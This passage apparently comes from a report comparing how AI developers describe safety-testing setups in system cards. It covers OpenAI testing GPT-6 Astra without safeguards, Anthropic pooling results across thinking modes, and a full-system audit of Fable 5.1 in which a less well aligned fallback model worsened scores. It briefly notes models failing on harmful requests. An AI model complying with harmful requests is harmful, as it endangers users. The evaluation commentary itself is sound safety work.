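Developers are fairly open about which configurations they tested in recent system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests to GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to check that the model was safe by itself. It tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. Testing without safeguards resembles the plan's runs with blocking disabled, but it can't show how often the filters would refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI also cautions that the model may not be reliable in other settings just because no failures were observed in testing.

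OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card shows performance as a curve across reasoning effort levels, which is more useful to a customer than a single average score. When users can choose whether thinking is on or off, Anthropic combines the harmful-request results from both modes. If a model failed on 0.2% of requests in one mode and 1.8% in the other, the combined figure would be 1%, and customers using the worse mode wouldn't know their failure rate was higher. This doesn't affect Fable 5.1, which always has thinking on.

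Anthropic also audited Fable 5.1 as a complete system, with its classifiers and fallback models working. This audit used about 720 scenarios, compared with about 4,100 sessions in the main audit of the model. Falling back to another model made the results slightly worse on several measures because the replacement was less well aligned, so adding safeguards does not always improve the scores.
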